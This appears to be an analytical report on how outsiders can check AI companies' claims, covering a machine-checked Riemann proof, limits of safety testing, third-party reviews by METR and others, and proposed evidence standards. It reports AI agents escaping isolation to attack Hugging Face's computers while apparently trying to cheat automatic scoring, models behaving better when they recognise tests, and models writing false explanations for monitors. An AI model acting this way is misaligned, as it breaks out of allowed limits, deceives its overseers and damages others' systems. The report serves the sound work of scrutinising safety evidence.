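The volunteers also considered that the proof's author, human or machine, might have exploited a fault in Lean or hidden harmful code among the files. They therefore ran the final checks on an exported copy that could not run any code. Two of the checking programs also came with a formal proof that they could not accept a false argument, provided the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

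Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the files and instructions for repeating his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He reported that the fastest checker took less than four minutes on a powerful computer. His log also listed two programs that could not process the proof because they were out of date. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, which anyone could run without Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

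The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's log confirms this version too, but the communities certified only the original hypothesis in their statement.

### What the proof leaves open

The checks established that the theorem is true, but hardly anyone could explain why. Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said he had not mastered all the mathematics himself. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award him the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

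Outsiders can also learn little from the proof about how Claude found it. Alpöge said he had directed the search and that Claude far outpaced him near the end, but outsiders cannot measure how much each contributed. They also don't know how often the same model fails on problems of similar difficulty. The failure rate behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts is unknown too, because a count of successes does not show how many attempts failed.

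Selective publication does not undermine the theorem, because a valid proof is just as valid if the model produced 1,000 failed ones first. A passed safety test, however, is weaker evidence when the developer could have hidden failures. Readers can therefore accept a theorem from a company whose judgement or motives they distrust, but they have much less reason to accept its statement that a model is safe.

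Safety claims are also harder to check because of what they assert. A proof gives the reader one complete argument to inspect. The claim that a model will not help anyone build a weapon covers every request that anyone might make, and no list of good answers can establish it. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as

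1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. Among 10 million similar requests, that would be about 30,000 failures. Even this limit assumes that real users ask the same kinds of question as the testers and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test. Attackers deliberately look for unusual questions, and Axios' sources doubted that models behave the same way under observation.

A model's dangers are easier to demonstrate than its safety. For example, maintainers could confirm the flaws that Mythos Preview had found even if they had no access to the model. Outsiders would have more trouble testing the November claim that models write false explanations for their monitors. A transcript could show what a model wrote, but researchers would need the model itself to investigate what had led to its answer.

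### Fear and the share offering

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the same week as Alpöge's announcement. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, given the coming share sale. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, but anyone who suspected a publicity stunt could check the proof with proof-checking software.

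People who suspected the same of the company's warnings had no such way to test them. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

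Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Sceptics had also voiced suspicions of fear marketing about Mythos Preview, but this time the audience included investors.

Some evidence suggests that the staff who spoke publicly were not marketing their companies. Coxon gave up his job and, according to NDTV, left before his shares in the company had vested and were his to keep, which he would be unlikely to do for a marketing campaign. Hubinger kept his job, so he sacrificed less, but telling future shareholders that the company has no plan for its most serious problem could make its shares harder to sell. Some of the unnamed employees who spoke to Axios in November wanted their companies to stop training new models, which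 would also be an unlikely message for a marketing campaign.

The warning also wasn't new. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going very badly the year before the share sale. People held these views long before the sale, so it can't explain why they held them, though it might explain why a company allowed or encouraged staff to repeat them.

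Coxon's personal sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but Coxon may still have misjudged the danger. The percentages are personal estimates that nobody can verify with a test. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price before the market opened on the day of the Axios report. This does not suggest that frightening news helps the company, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a share price can move for many reasons on a single morning.

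The share sale also affected what Anthropic could say. After OpenAI published its perplexity scores, several people called on Anthropic to do the same. thezvi notes that until 14 December Anthropic was in a quiet period, during which securities law limits what a newly listed company can say, and that investors might sue if the scores seemed like something the sale documents should have included. Anthropic's silence in those weeks is therefore weak evidence that it had something to hide.

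Amodei had called in September for the industry to "pace the frontier", but Anthropic told investors in those documents that his appeal "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over false statements in such documents, so the company had a strong reason to word this one carefully. Amodei may sincerely want every company to slow down together while being unwilling to do so alone, but his appeal is not evidence that Anthropic had slowed its own work.

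## Outside reviewers and proposed standards of evidence, 2025 to 2026

Most people will never see the records that could settle whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning. A third-party evaluator might see them, but readers then have to trust the evaluator, so the terms of each review matter.

A developer's power to block a report matters less if readers know the review is happening, because they would notice if the report never appeared. If the developer secretly hires five reviewers and publishes only one endorsement, that endorsement is weaker evidence, just as a pass is weaker evidence when it is the only published result of five private tests. Even a reviewer named in advance may soften a report for fear that the developer will block it.

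### Two competitors test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which covered flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine human oversight. The companies chose each other as reviewers, and each published its own findings on 27 August.

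ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* says that the companies tested the models through the ordinary developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed. Outsiders could therefore test the same models, but not with those filters relaxed.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models that reason before answering, such as o3 and Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. An unofficial summary of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* says o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures. This finding is easier to believe because Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that a competitor's model had beaten its own.

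A competitor has the skill to find faults in a model and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, which gave both a reason to be lenient. The exercise covered only models that were already on sale, and OpenAI (2025) noted that it had launched GPT-5 since the tests.

### METR reviews Anthropic's risk report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to unpublished evidence. It first examined one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

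According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the report's full text, including five passages cut from the public version, along with a draft of an internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR sent Anthropic a first draft of its review after two weeks. METR mainly assessed Anthropic's argument but also drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities. This kind of review is better at finding weak steps in a company's reasoning than dangers the company never considered.

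METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims it rated. It fully agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five, and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's main worry was that the model might recognise a test and behave better than usual.

One disagreement concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Readers could have found the original answers in the system card, but few compare two long documents this closely.

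METR could also ask about things no public document mentioned. Anthropic told it privately that one experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

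METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model, so the review supports the release decision less strongly than it supports the later judgement that the risk was low.

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto it entirely. METR reworded one minor point about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said the change did not affect its major conclusions. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR still wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

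Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the review of the original (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see which problems METR found before Anthropic fixed them.

METR's next review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), covered Anthropic's claims about models that automate AI research. METR again criticised the use of staff surveys. The review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not address Mythos Preview, which readers were debating by then.

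### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. The three worked together, and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a copy of the report that METR published. The two reports therefore count as one investigation, although Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, refers to technical reports by two independent firms.

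According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved but offers little evidence on whether OpenAI could prevent another attack.

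The investigators' evidence improved over their three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out this sample's limitations, OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main communication channel. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report. Anthropic's contractors also used an unrepresentative sample when they checked the most severe of Mythos Preview's reported flaws instead of a random selection.

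The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to the model either. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour, interview staff and search the training data.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They checked its work by hand where they could.

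METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The same policy presumably covered its reviews of Anthropic's reports. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100. A statement on the first page says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't see what OpenAI removed, but they have the investigators' opinion of whether it mattered.

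The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admitted that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. A reviewer who needs another invitation has a reason to be tactful even if the company pays nothing. Wagner's description of Meta's election project as "independence by permission" also fits this investigation.

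### Evaluators inside the companies

Many outside tests cover only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by questioning the final version. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It hoped to do this work itself, so it stood to benefit from the argument.

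In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but an unfavourable report could hurt Anthropic, a partner it earns money from.

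Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work at the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms, which no longer include the veto METR had disliked.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, including Apollo (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the length of Apollo's project. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publishing terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists limits on Apollo's access.

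| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Only with staff OpenAI has authorised, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Limits on access | No customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and usually no details of model design | Only agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
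| Company's power over the report | Can remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can ask to remove confidential material, including supporting evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether they think the company removed too much | How removals and missing confirmations affect their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no records, Apollo can't report the failure. It can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether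 accurate information from employees is published.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. In the same NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise.

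The other three projects at OpenAI have different aims. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it gives the public less to rely on than a report written for outsiders would.

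In October, before these projects began, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Evaluators will learn less from interviews if employees think they could be fired for speaking honestly.

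### The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS

These reviews happened only because a developer agreed to them. In May 2026, four computer scientists at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS limit the safety claims authors may make when nobody independent can check their evidence (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*).

They start from what they call an "evidential inversion." Most machine learning researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important, but in research on the safety of the most advanced models they often get less. For example, anyone can rerun a standard image recognition test with public code and images, but a company that says its model gives no serious help with weapons may publish only a paragraph of prose.

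Vishwarupe and colleagues base this ranking partly on the Transparency Index and partly on their own judgement. Some of the pattern is justified, because tests involving weapons are more dangerous to publish than tests involving pictures of dogs. The proposal allows for this by letting authors keep dangerous material private if they accept closer review or make a weaker claim.

The rule would cover claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. It would cover an ordinary test score only if the authors used it to support such a claim. It would also cover any paper reporting a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or help with weapons, whatever the result.

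Authors would submit a claim inventory that lists each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, how much of that evidence they will share, and the remaining uncertainty. They would also state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running. Each claim would then belong to one of three tiers.

In the claim "external testers found no uplift above the threshold," uplift is the extra help that a model gives someone, and the threshold is the amount the developer considers too dangerous.

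| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the authors could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using the published questions, scoring rules, code and model version | The testers found no uplift above the threshold |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | The same, subject to the reviewers' caveats |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the original study | External testing took place, but this cannot show that the model is below the threshold or safe to release |

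In the public tier, a university could repeat the test and might find that the threshold was too high or the questions too easy. Most real tests of whether a model can help with weapons would probably not qualify for this tier, because the questions or answers could help an attacker.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example for the controlled tier, with 2,400 questions. The panel accepts the claim but notes that the researchers making it had not allowed for the automated scorer's disagreement with human judges on about 8% of a sample of answers. It also notes that they tested the model without the extra software that lets it act as an agent, and did not examine whether it recognised that it was being tested.

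The scoring problem alone could reverse the result. Suppose the danger threshold is 20% useful answers and the automated scorer counts 15%. If every disagreement is a useful answer that the scorer missed, the true figure is 15 + 8 = 23%, above the threshold. The panel in the example still calls the claim adequately supported, so readers would need to check its caveats as well as its verdict.

In the restricted tier, the authors could mention the external testing only as background. Vishwarupe and colleagues list live tests of help with weapons as an example of evidence that might belong in this tier, but they place their own invented weapons test in the controlled tier. A company would therefore have a strong reason to argue for the controlled tier, where it could still say that its model was below the threshold.

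### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that the most important evidence is too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a small panel can examine it in confidence, as medical ethics boards do with patients' records. This works in principle, but few people are both qualified and independent. Panel members would have to withdraw if they had collaborated with the company in the previous five years. A strict reading of this rule could exclude staff of the UK institute that tested Mythos Preview from judging Anthropic's papers.

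The panel would also have little time. The proposal would start with at most five papers per conference and allow 40 to 60 hours for each, divided among five to seven people, or roughly 6 to 12 hours per person. By comparison, METR spent two weeks on its first draft about Opus 4.6 and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. A NeurIPS panel could notice a missing threshold or a badly chosen scorer, but it would probably not have time to repeat a difficult experiment.

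A second objection is that companies would stop submitting safety papers and publish them on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers could learn something about a company's claim from its refusal to share evidence even in confidence. The first answer is weak, since OpenAI launched GPT-4 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with reports they had written themselves. The second is better, because the rule would at least stop companies from using the conference's reputation to support claims that nobody could check. But if companies left, other researchers would lose whatever details those papers would have contained.

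The third objection is that models and their safeguards change, so a reproducible result may not describe the product people use. Under the proposal, authors would have to state exactly what they tested. If Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's classifiers a week after a test, readers would know that the result applied to the old version, but someone would have to test the new version to find out how it behaved.

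### Reporting standards and audit levels

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is less demanding than the Oxford proposal. It lists what developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, such as how the test relates to a real threat, how they scored it, and how human experts performed. A developer could follow it without letting anyone rerun the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their claim inventory to fit with STREAM, but they would also restrict what authors can conclude from unshared evidence.

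*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) covers audits of companies, not papers. It proposes four assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly an auditor has checked a developer. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

For the claim about uplift, STREAM would help readers understand how the testers reached their result, and the Oxford panel would check whether the evidence supported it. An auditor at the highest level would also try to confirm that the company had not hidden an earlier test with a worse result. The Hugging Face investigation would probably rank low on this scale because it was brief and relied on records from OpenAI.

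### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Companies admit the embedded evaluators voluntarily. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is not legally enforceable. OpenAI says its November agreements support this pledge. A contract may bind a company for the length of a project, but the accord would not force the company to renew it after an embarrassing report.

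The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike METR, which needs an invitation to examine a model, the Commission can demand access and fine companies that refuse.

California requires disclosures under SB 53 and has also turned to a registry of auditors, while Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty to hold reviews prevents a company from cancelling them when they become inconvenient, but readers will still need to know who selects and pays the auditor and how much of its report becomes public.

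A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this allegation. If the case goes ahead, California can ask a court to order OpenAI to give the state's lawyers its internal records, including records on subjects that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded.
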